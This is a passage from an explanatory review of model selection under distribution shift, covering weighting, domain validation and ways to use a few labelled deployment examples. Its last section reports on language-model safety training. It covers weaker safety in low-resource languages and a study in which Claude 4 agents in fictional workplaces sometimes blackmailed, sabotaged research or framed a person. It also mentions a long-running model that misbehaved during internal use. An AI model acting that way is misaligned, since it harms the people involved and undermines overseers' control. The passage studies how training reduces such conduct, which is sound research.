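Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that stand in for slow physical simulations of hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heat sinks. They trained 1,508 networks and selected among them by source error, importance weighting or Deep Embedded Validation. No criterion was consistently best. For each of 13 combinations of task and network type, they identified the pairing of training method and selection criterion that did best on the target data. Six of these pairings used source error, four used importance weighting and three used Deep Embedded Validation.

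The benchmark is a hard test for weighting because Setinek and colleagues made the shifts by dividing the range of a design parameter, such as the thickness of a metal slab, into regions that don't overlap. The inputs therefore don't meet the condition that lets p(x) cancel. They still conclude that the selection criterion arguably matters as much as the training method.

Lawal and colleagues asked whether tuning a model on source data helps at all once conditions change. They tuned eight methods on seven engineering datasets, with five runs each, and compared every tuned model with the same method at its default settings. The models predicted a range for a quantity, and the score penalised both wide ranges and ranges that missed the true value.

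| Test conditions | Correlation between gain in validation and gain in test | Tuned model beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 0.33 | 59% |
| Same range of conditions, different proportions | 0.40 | 58% |
| New conditions | 0.04 | 49% |

When the test conditions also occurred in the source data, a gain in validation weakly predicted a gain in the test. Under new conditions, such as a heatwave hotter than any day on record, tuning was as likely to worsen the test result as to improve it. In most of these datasets, nothing in the source data could distinguish good candidates from bad ones. For example, one tuned setting controls how quickly a data point's influence on a model's predictions fades with distance. Choosing it by validation made one method's score 60% better for the heating needs of buildings with unusually large windows, but 419% worse for ship turbines at high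 speed.

### When the answers change in frequency

Weighting also works for label shift if the weights are based on answers instead of inputs. Each example's weight is then q(y)/p(y), the frequency of its answer in deployment divided by its frequency in training. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that their proof also covers this case. But the developer doesn't know q(y), and finding it would seem to require labels from deployment.

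In an invented example, two models predict flu from patients' symptoms, and the share of patients with flu rises from 5% in summer to 30% in January.

| | Flu patients detected | Other patients cleared | Accuracy in summer | Accuracy in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% | 98% | 96.1% | 86.6% |
| Model D | 90% | 92% | 91.9% | 91.4% |

A developer who validates on summer patients would choose C, which is worse in January. But flu patients have the same symptoms all year, so the first two columns don't change, and the developer needs only the share of January patients who have flu. The developer can calculate this from the models' output. If D flags 32.6% of the unlabelled January patients, the share s must satisfy 0.90s + 0.08(1 − s) = 0.326, which gives s = 30%.

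In *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) developed a more elaborate version that handles many categories. They train all the candidates once and keep them. For each new batch of unlabelled data, they estimate each candidate's accuracy and use the one with the highest estimate.

The method was tested on more than two dozen public datasets, using 1,000 batches of 100 examples from each. The proportions of the answers varied widely between batches. The method reached an average accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 74.5% for choosing one model by ordinary validation. The two did about equally well when the proportions had changed little, and the method's advantage grew with the size of the shift.

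The results varied widely between datasets. On German credit records, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.9%, which accounts for more than a third of the average gain. On wine ratings, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 34.9%. The test also suited the method, because Volpi and colleagues resampled existing data in a way that kept the mix of inputs for each answer the same. In a real flu season, milder cases might also start coming to the clinic, and the detection rates from summer would no longer hold.

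### When past decisions determine which outcomes are known

So far, every example in the source data has had a label. Hospitals and banks often lack some labels because their own decisions determine which ones exist. A laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, and a bank learns whether someone repays only if it approved the loan. The labelled cases can therefore differ from the unlabelled ones, so a model's error on them can be a poor estimate of its error on all cases, even at the institution that supplied the data.

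Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for covariate shift together. Let D be 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it isn't, and let π(x) be the probability that the source hospital tests a patient with record x. The expected error in deployment is

E_p[ (q(x)/p(x)) · (D/π(x)) · ℓ(x, y) ]

Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. At the source hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients are older, and doctors test 10% of the older patients and 50% of the younger. At the new hospital, half the patients are older, so the model's true error is 20%. Among the 420 tested patients at the source hospital, the error is only 11%, because just 20 of them are older. Correcting only for the age difference between the hospitals raises the estimate to 13%. Correcting for both age and testing rates gives each tested older patient a weight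 of 2.5 × 10 = 25 and each tested younger patient a weight of 0.625 × 2 = 1.25, where the first factor corrects for age and the second for testing. The estimate is then 20%, which matches the true error.

Multiplying by two weights makes the estimate even less stable than multiplying by one. Ulichney and Coston therefore fit a second model that predicts the size of the error from a patient's record, and average its predictions over the unlabelled patients at the new hospital. They then use the weights only to correct this average for the second model's mistakes on tested patients. If the second model is good, the corrections are small and large weights affect the estimate less. The remaining bias depends on the second model's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so both can be somewhat wrong without adding much bias.

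They tried the method on eICU, the intensive-care records that Shen and colleagues used to study adding hospitals. When they simulated outcomes and testing decisions for real patient records, the method had less bias at the three shifted hospitals than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. Its typical total error was among the lowest but not always the lowest, and at one hospital correcting for covariate shift alone did about as well. With real outcomes, the methods sometimes disagreed considerably, but nobody can tell which was right because the untested patients have no results to compare with.

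The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to test and the outcome. If doctors tested patients who looked pale but did not record the paleness, the estimate would be biased, and in Ulichney and Coston's simulations the bias grew with the strength of these unrecorded influences. The experiments measured how well the method estimates one model's error, but not how often it picks the best of several models. A bias that is equal for all candidates would not change their ranking.

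### Leaving out a whole domain

All of these methods need some information about the deployment conditions. A developer who has none, but has data from several domains, can treat each one in turn as if it were new. For example, with images from five cities, the developer trains five models with the same settings, leaving a different city out of the training data each time, and tests each model on the omitted city. The developer averages the five scores, repeats the process for other settings, and trains the final model on all five cities using the settings with the best average.

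Leave-one-domain-out validation compares models by how well they perform on a domain left out of training. With labeled images from five cities, for example, each candidate model is trained on four and scored on the fifth, and this is repeated until each city has been left out once. A model can't score well by relying on something peculiar to one city, such as the design of its traffic lights, as it could if the training and validation images came from the same cities. The method assumes that the next city will differ from the five in roughly the way they differ from one another, and it takes five times as many training runs as a single split.

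Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test bench called DomainBed to compare methods for coping with unseen domains. It offers three ways to select a model:

- validation on held-out examples pooled from all the training domains;
- leave-one-domain-out validation;
- validation on labelled examples from the test domain, which a real developer wouldn't have.

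Researchers had been choosing settings in different ways for the methods they compared. A special training method typically has an extra setting, such as the strength of a penalty. If its inventors choose the value using labels from the test domain, some of the method's success may come from those labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods under equal conditions on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialized methods. None of the fourteen methods in the published version of the study beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Much of the earlier apparent progress may therefore have come from differences in tuning and model selection.

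Even DomainBed doesn't fully keep the test domain from influencing model selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that researchers can choose the range of settings to search after seeing which ones work on the test data. It also objects that the protocol allows different settings for each test domain, whereas a deployed model has to work in many unseen domains with the same settings.

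### A selection rule fixed in advance

The same problem affects selection rules. Someone who tries ten rules on the same benchmarks and reports the best will probably find one that seems to work. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, avoided this by developing a rule on two image collections and fixing it before testing it on two others.

An earlier experiment gave some reason for doubt. Zaveri chose settings by leave-one-domain-out validation, weighting the average and worst scores equally. Compared with pooled validation, accuracy in the new domain was 0.12 points lower for pictures in different styles, which could easily be chance, and 0.34 points lower for product reviews, which was less likely to be chance.

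The new rule kept more of the information from pooled validation. For each target domain, Zaveri trained a network with 64 combinations of settings and kept the 16 that did best in pooled validation. Among these, the rule picks the combination with the highest

average accuracy on left-out domains − standard deviation between those domains

For example, a network that scores 80%, 78% and 40% on three left-out domains gets 66 − 18.4 = 47.6, while one that scores 65%, 64% and 63% gets 64 − 0.8 = 63.2. The rule picks the second network because its scores vary less, even though its average is lower.

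The test used photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations and images of the interiors of ten car models. Each location or car model was the new domain in turn. The gains over pooled validation alone are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over categories.

| Test data | New domains | Average gain | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 4 | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| Car interiors | 10 | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
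| Both, with equal weight | 14 | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the overall gain runs from −0.685 to +0.960, so the experiment found no reliable benefit. The average gain is positive when the two datasets are weighted equally, but about −0.05 when the 14 domains are weighted equally. Results for single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3.

In all 14 cases, the rule picked settings that scored better on the left-out domains than those picked by pooled validation, but only five of these choices were better in the new domain. Zaveri suggests several possible reasons without settling on one. The differences between the source domains may not resemble the difference to the new one. Each model in leave-one-domain-out validation also trains on one domain fewer than the final model, so its best settings may not be the best for the final model. And a standard deviation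 calculated from three domains is very noisy.

Pooled validation may also have left little room for improvement. On the eight domains used to develop the rule, Zaveri measured how all 64 combinations performed in the new domain. Their ranking in pooled validation agreed well with their ranking in the new domain (correlations of 0.81 and 0.94 for the two datasets), much as accuracies on ordinary and shifted tests often rise together. Pooled validation's pick was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64. The best combination beat the median one by 3 to 10 points, so selection still mattered, but pooled validation had already achieved most of that gain.

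The result is good evidence against a large average benefit from this rule on data like these. It does not show that the rule is useless, because the interval extends almost 0.9 points above the estimate, and an experiment of this size would usually miss a real gain of half a point. The experiment also covered only one rule, one type of pretrained network and very short training runs. Other ways of using left-out domains might do better, but Zaveri's later attempts were not encouraging. None of the nine variants tried on all four image datasets met the criteria Zaveri had set for pursuing a variant further. When Zaveri used three of the datasets to determine the rule and tested it on the fourth, the average result was 0.4 points worse than pooled validation.

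## How should a small number of labelled deployment examples be used?

A developer who can pay for some labels from the deployment conditions can choose a model with less guesswork by comparing candidates on those labelled examples. DomainBed includes this selection method, but developers without such labels cannot use it. The labels are usually few. Suppose the transport service has 400 labelled night images. Its developers can train on them, use them to choose among candidate models, or keep them for a final test of the chosen model.

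### Why one example cannot do all three jobs

A model trained on an image may have memorised its label, so a correct answer on that image is weak evidence about new ones. Using labelled images to choose among models causes a milder version of the same problem, because the model with the best score may have been lucky. Suppose 20 candidates are each right on 80% of all night images, and the developers test them on the same 100. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best score would be about 87% on average. With 400 images it would still be nearly 84%. Real candidates share many of their errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

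The developers can use the images to choose a model and then train that model on them, but they need fresh images to test how good the result is.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for wildlife surveys, found that studies usually take their validation data from a benchmark and almost never count the cost of labelling it. It recommends two separate labelling budgets, one for training examples chosen for their usefulness and one for examples that represent the deployment conditions.

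### How many labels a test needs

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent random examples will fall within this margin of p about 95% of the time:

margin ≈ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, 100 examples give a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 percentage points, and 400 examples give about 4. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so a margin of 1 point takes about 6,100. A hundred labels are therefore enough to reject a detector that finds 60% of pedestrians when the service requires 80%, but not to tell 80% from 85%. The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but 100 consecutive frames from one street contain much less information than 100 frames from different nights.

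Comparing two models can need fewer labels than measuring either one precisely. Let b be the share of examples that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right. If both models face the same examples, the margin on the difference in accuracy is

margin ≈ 1.96 · √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Testing two models on the same images can make the comparison more precise. Suppose one model is right on 85% of images and another on 80%. If the developers test each on its own 400 images, the margin of error on the difference is 5.3 points, so a 5-point lead could be chance. If they test both on the same 400, and the better model alone is right on 7% of them and the weaker one alone on 2%, the margin falls to 2.9 points. Separate test sets would need about 1,300 images each to match that. The margin shrinks because the models share many errors, so it would be wider for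 two models that fail on quite different images.

The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives a bound in which the loss from choosing imperfectly grows with √(log M / n), where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of validation labels. Going from 10 candidates to 100 doubles log M, so the same guarantee needs only twice as many labels. A modest random sample can also work well in practice. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) evaluates methods that keep adjusting a model while it is in use. Settings selected using 100 target examples, chosen at random and labelled, usually came within 1% of the accuracy of the best choice.

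### Labelling the images that separate the candidates

In the example of two models, only 36 of the 400 images helped show which was better, because both models were right or both were wrong on the other 364. The developers could have found many of those 364 without labels, since two models that give the same answer must be right or wrong together. Active model selection therefore uses the candidates' predictions on unlabelled examples to decide which examples a person should label.

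*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) proposes CODA, a method for choosing between models that sort inputs into categories. CODA adds up all the candidates' predictions for each image and takes the category with the highest total as a provisional answer. It then uses these answers to fill in a confusion matrix for each candidate, a table of how often the model answers "coyote", say, when the right answer is "bobcat". The provisional answers may be wrong, so these starting values get little weight. From the tables, CODA calculates P, each candidate's probability of being the most accurate.

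To pick the next image, CODA works out how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best:

gain(x) = H(P) − Σ π(c | x) · H(P_c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. π(c | x) is the estimated probability that image x belongs to category c, and P_c is what P would become if a person labelled the image c. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be best, so the entropy is 1 bit. If they behave identically on an image, they remain equally likely whatever its label, and the gain is 0. If they disagree on an image and either label would make one of them 80% likely to be best, the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits. CODA selects the image with the largest gain for labelling, updates the tables and repeats. Each label updates a whole row of a table, so one labelled bobcat changes the estimates for every image that probably shows a bobcat.

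Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. On over half the tasks, it found a model within one point of the best candidate's accuracy using fewer than 25 labels, and on over 80% it needed fewer than 100. They report that CODA needed over 70% fewer labels than the previous best method.

They also recorded, after each of the first 100 labels, how far the currently chosen model was behind the best one. CODA had the smallest total shortfall on 18 tasks. Its total was smaller than random labelling's on 22 tasks and larger on four. The table gives the average shortfall over the 100 steps, in percentage points, for six of the tasks.

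| Task | Random labelling | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (WILDS) | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Land use in satellite images (WILDS) | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Tumours in tissue slides (WILDS) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Toxic online comments (WILDS) | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Photographs, for models trained on paintings | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 3.7 | 22.3 |

The four WILDS tasks are probably the fairest test for changed conditions, because Kay and colleagues kept only those where selecting a model on the usual validation set gave one more than a point below the best. CODA won on two of them and lost on the other two.

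CODA's worst failure was on the grammar task, where its choice was 0.4 points behind the best model after 50 labels and 56 points behind after 100, because it had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer. One answer was much more common than CODA had estimated. The online comments were also lopsided, and the best model there was 98% accurate on the common class but only 54% on the rare one. CODA did well on the wildlife cameras, where some animals are far more common than others, so imbalance alone doesn't make it fail. Still, a developer with lopsided data would be wise to check the chosen model on some random examples.

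The final test still needs a random sample, because CODA favours images on which good candidate models disagree. These images tend to be harder than average, so a model's accuracy on them is not an estimate of its accuracy in use.

### Training on the labels or choosing with them

The most direct comparison of the two uses comes from Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*. They wanted a network trained on scenes from a video game to work on real street images, assigning every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. They used the same labelled real images either to train the network further or to choose settings for six methods that adapt it with unlabelled real images. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 for a perfect match, and each figure is an average over 30 random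 draws.

| Labelled real images | Used for training | Used to choose settings, best method | Used to choose settings, weakest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 | 49.5 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 50.1 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 40.1 |
| 50 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 40.4 |

A single labelled image was enough to choose settings that reached 96% to 99% of each method's best score. Selection then stopped improving, and it can't do better than the best candidate however many labels are used. Training on the labelled images gave poor results at first but kept improving, and it overtook the best adaptation method at about 40 images. With a different source of artificial scenes, training's lead at 100 images was larger, at 58.3 to 50.7.

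The crossover point won't carry over directly to other tasks. Each of these images has a label for every pixel, so 40 of them contain far more information than 40 photographs labelled "animal" or "empty". Training was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it didn't use the unlabelled images.

Text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on cheap, error-prone labels when a few clean labels were also available. With fewer than five clean labels per category, using them to choose settings worked better than training on them. Training usually worked better once there were 10 or 20 per category. For finding names in text, training was already better with 50 clean sentences on one dataset but needed about 400 on another. Using the clean labels to choose settings and then training on them improved on choosing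 alone in most cases. The study dealt with bad labels rather than changed conditions, but the trade-off is the same.

*GeSS* (2023), a benchmark of scientific data, found that further training on a small number of labelled target examples sometimes made a model worse, particularly when the shift was mild.

Training on labelled examples can also be combined with adaptation to unlabelled ones. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, took detectors trained on clear street scenes and adapted them to fog with unlabelled images. Labelling a random 5% of the foggy images and simply training on them as well raised average precision by 4.7 to 8.3 points, depending on the adaptation method. They then tried ten ways of getting more out of the same labels, and none helped consistently. For example, using the labels as a small validation set to decide how confident a detection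 must be before the detector trains on it changed the score by between −0.5 and +3.7 points.

Labelled deployment examples can also help to choose other training data. In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) briefly trained language models on a small set of deployment examples, then selected the examples in a large pool for which the models' predictions had changed most. Training on the selected examples gave a lower error in most cases than methods that use the deployment examples only for validation.

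### How to divide them

Wang and colleagues also found that training on all the labelled images for a sensible fixed time worked better than holding some out to decide when to stop. With 50 images, training on all of them scored 52.7, compared with 51.9 when 40 were used for training and 10 for stopping, and 48.2 when the split was reversed. With 100 images, training on all of them scored 55.9, compared with 53.7 for an even split.

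More validation data isn't always better, even when it is freely available. *ε-Seg++* (2026) trained a network to outline structures in microscope images using 20,000 labelled points. Choosing the training checkpoint with 98,000 validation labels gave an overlap score of 0.817 out of 1, while choosing with a random 5,000 of them gave 0.830 on average. The validation pool was probably not fully representative of the test images, because this result would be unlikely if both ranked the checkpoints the same way. Averaging the five best checkpoints gave 0.835 and protected against unlucky draws.

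A developer may also need labels to guarantee a limit on the error rate. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, considered a hospital that wants to accept a model's more confident answers about medical images without review, provided that no more than 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. The hospital can use all its labels to find a safe confidence threshold, or use half to retrain the confidence score first. With 1,000 labelled questions and five models sharing one threshold, retraining raised the share of answers the hospital could safely accept from 6.8% to 37.6%. But with 500 questions and a single model whose confidence score was already good, the hospital could accept 48.7% of answers when all the labels went to the threshold. Retraining first cut that to 5.1%, because only half the labels remained to certify the threshold. For the five models together,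 retraining on a quarter of the 500 labels instead of half raised the share from 9.8% to 14.5%.

In the same study, each question had five answers, one per model. Treating them as independent would have overcounted the evidence. For one confidence score, it would have appeared to justify accepting 26.9% of answers instead of 6.0%, and the error would have exceeded the limit.

Cross-validation partly makes up for having few labelled examples, because each one is used for training in some rounds and for testing in others. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) used it to choose settings with as few as four target examples, and accuracy was mostly within 10% of what a large validation set would have given. In simulations in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), repeating the split 20 times was equivalent to having a test set 2.2 to 10.5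 times larger than a single split provides, with the smallest gains at 5 to 10 labels. The final score still needs a separate check because the same examples have been reused so many times.

For the 400 night images, a reasonable plan is to set aside 100 at random for the final test and train on the other 300, using cross-validation within those 300 to choose any settings that matter. If the estimate of the service's accuracy must be within 4 points, though, the test will need all 400.

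### When the test set itself lacks night images

The margin of error accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, so it doesn't show whether the test set has the wrong mix of conditions. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, a study from the software company Kitware, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such test sets with synthetic night images. They used these images only for testing, not for training.

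Two test sets were built with too few night images. One had 864 day and 100 night images from wildlife cameras, and the task was to classify whether an animal was present. The other had 1,000 day and 100 night images from BDD100K, a collection of dashboard-camera images, and the task was object detection.

To find the gap, Hashemi and colleagues used a model that matches images with text. It compared each picture with short descriptions of opposite conditions, such as day and night or clear weather and rain, and assigned the closer one. It identified night images with about 95% precision and recall for the wildlife cameras and 98% for the driving data. To check which rare conditions were likely to matter, the researchers then sorted the images into six clusters by their representation inside a network and measured the share of each condition's images that landed in the same cluster. Night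 had the highest share in both datasets, at 79% and 81%. The measure favours rare conditions because a small group fits into one cluster more easily.

An image generator then turned the day pictures into night ones, keeping the animals, cars and labels in place. Hashemi and colleagues also compared a model trained only on real day images with one trained on real day and night images. The wildlife scores are F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, and the driving scores are average precision. Both run from 0 to 1.

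| Test images | Wildlife: day-only model | Wildlife: day-and-night model | Driving: day-only model | Driving: day-and-night model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Synthetic night | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Original test set | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| With synthetic night added | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
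| With more real night added | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

On the original test sets, the day-only model scored slightly higher. Adding synthetic night images reversed the order in both cases, as did adding real ones. Scores on the synthetic and real night images were close.

It's less clear that the developers needed synthetic images for this. Each original test set already had 100 real night images. For the wildlife cameras, the two models differ so much at night that a separate score on those images would very likely have exposed the problem, and giving the images more weight might have corrected the overall score. Hashemi and colleagues didn't compare their method with either approach.

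The generator also needed real night images. Hashemi and colleagues trained a separate generator for each dataset on its real day and night pictures. Those pictures didn't need labels for animals or cars, so the method mainly saves labelling, as with synthetic training images.

A generator from the wrong dataset was much less reliable for the wildlife cameras, whose night pictures are mostly grey infrared images. When the driving generator made their night images, the day-only model scored 0.282 and the day-and-night model 0.341, a gap of 0.06 compared with 0.37 on real night images. When the wildlife generator made night images for the driving dataset, the scores were 0.366 and 0.409, almost the same as on real night images. Yet the statistical check meant to catch bad synthetic images had rated these driving images as less like real night images than ordinary day images were. For object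 detection, then, passing or failing the check was a poor guide to whether synthetic images would rank the models correctly.

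## Do these strategies work for language models and their safety training?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on examples of the behaviour they want. Safety training is the part of this later stage that aims to make the model refuse dangerous requests and keep to its instructions.

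Conditions change for a language model when people write to it in a language that was rare in training, when a conversation runs much longer than the training examples, or when the model works as an agent. An agent uses software tools, for example to read e-mail, run code or buy things, instead of only replying to a person. The model should refuse a request for help with fraud whether it is written in Thai or English, so a change of language is mostly a covariate shift. Moving from chat to tool use is closer to domain generalization if none of the safety examples involved tools.

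### Pretraining text and performance on other text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, checked whether the line that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers has a counterpart in language models. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one they measured the loss, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the correct text, on general web text and on the right answers to test questions. Checkpoints that shared their pretraining text followed a curve:

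L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text is the loss on general text, and L_test is the loss on the test questions. E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that any amount of training on that pretraining text could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Making a model larger or training it longer moved it along its curve. Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve a lot, changing the architecture shifted it only slightly, and changing the learning rate or the length of text a model processes at once did not shift it noticeably. The table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design. Each model had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). MMLU consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag consists of questions about how an everyday scene continues.

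| Pretraining text | Model | Loss on general text | Loss on five question sets | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

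Changing the architecture shifted the average loss on the questions by at most 0.16, while replacing FineWeb-Edu with either of the other collections raised it by 0.64 to 0.87. Much of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from MMLU, which it probably resembles because its makers selected web pages for their educational content. Without MMLU, the advantage shrinks to between about 0.15 and 0.45. C4 gave the best results on HellaSwag, so no source was best for every test, as with image-text models.

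The models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did worse on the questions than the FineWeb-Edu models. Part of the general text came from The Pile, which gave these models an advantage on that loss. A developer can therefore use the loss to choose among models pretrained on the same text, but using it to choose between pretraining texts is risky.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues swapped whole collections, so their results provide little evidence about the best proportions within a mixture. They also compared public models trained on The Pile with and without its duplicate documents, and even this difference shifted the curve slightly. Their conclusion about architecture applies to common designs under conventional training. Some public models strayed from the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters to encode input words and to predict output words.

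### Safety training in one language

Most safety examples are in English. Shin and Hwang (2026) report in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* that models tuned for languages with little training text tend to give more unsafe answers than models tuned for widely used languages.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the networks' internal patterns to find the reason. Harmful requests in one of these languages produced similar patterns whether they were literal translations or used local expressions, and both were only weakly connected to the patterns that English safety training had shaped. This evidence is correlational. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested for a causal link by disabling parts of the network. The model was safer in languages that shared more safety-related pathways with widely used ones, and its safety in those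 languages also fell more when the researchers disabled the shared pathways. English safety training thus seems to carry over to another language to the extent that the model processes the two in the same way, much as training on several visual styles helped with sketches but hardly at all with doodles.

Adding training examples in other languages helps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a model trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. It did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English examples, and the benefit extended to languages outside the nine. Close resemblance to the training data cannot explain the benefit in those other languages, so variety probably contributed. Data quality may matter more than quantity, as one study in the review found for Hindi.

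Translations can still help. *Who Bridges Safety?* trained models on English-style safety examples paired with their translations and got the lowest average rate of harmful answers among the methods it compared. The method also concentrated the training on the shared pathways, so the data account for only part of the result. Shin and Hwang made answers safer without new examples by moving layers from a model with English safety training into one tuned for another language.

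### From chat to tools

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional workplaces where they could pursue their goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. Nearly all of their safety training had been chat without tools.

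Kutasov and colleagues considered whether another part of training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but they mostly blame the gap in the safety data. They think that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had attached to the Claude character.

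They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, agent behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, agent also explains its values (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more examples (85 million tokens) | 1% |
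| Chats that advise a user facing a dilemma (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| The same kind of chats, without the final revision of the answers | 19% |

The second row is surprising because misbehaviour fell by only 7 points, even though every example showed an agent refusing a temptation very much like those in the test. Training on better answers to the same sort of scenario removed most of the remaining misbehaviour. The advice chats were much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text from scenarios similar to the test.

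Resemblance to the test was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. The unfamiliar format wasn't enough either, because the advice chats did little until Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The quality of the answers made the largest difference in both formats. Kutasov and colleagues think the explanations mattered most, but the revision could have improved the answers in other ways.

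Training a model on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice chats scored best on overall misbehaviour in a broader automated audit.

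Varying the training data had a smaller, separate effect. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, kept the requests unchanged, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. Models trained partly on these altered exercises improved faster on the agent scenarios, by a small but statistically significant margin. In another experiment, documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

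All of these figures come from one company's models and a few invented scenarios. Academic studies of agents have reached different conclusions about how far safe behaviour generalizes. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe demonstrator or one that ignored safety. Both were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the models imitated the safe one considerably less well. The study's explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in complicated ways. Deleting a file, for instance, may be the purpose of one task but seriously harmful in another. More examples from the same few tasks may therefore not be enough to make models behave safely on new ones.

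*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) is more encouraging. It set up a defence against harmful multi-step tasks using 55 tasks with a file system, then tested it without further adjustment on eight other kinds of tool, including a database and a shopping site. It transferred well to nearly all of them. But the defence was purpose-built, whereas the less encouraging study used plain imitation.

Later training can undo some of the gains from safety training, but in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the improvement remained after a round of training for helpfulness. The researchers had expected a much larger loss, because earlier studies of chat models had found one.

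### Longer conversations

Long runs can expose failures that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for long periods and misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer.

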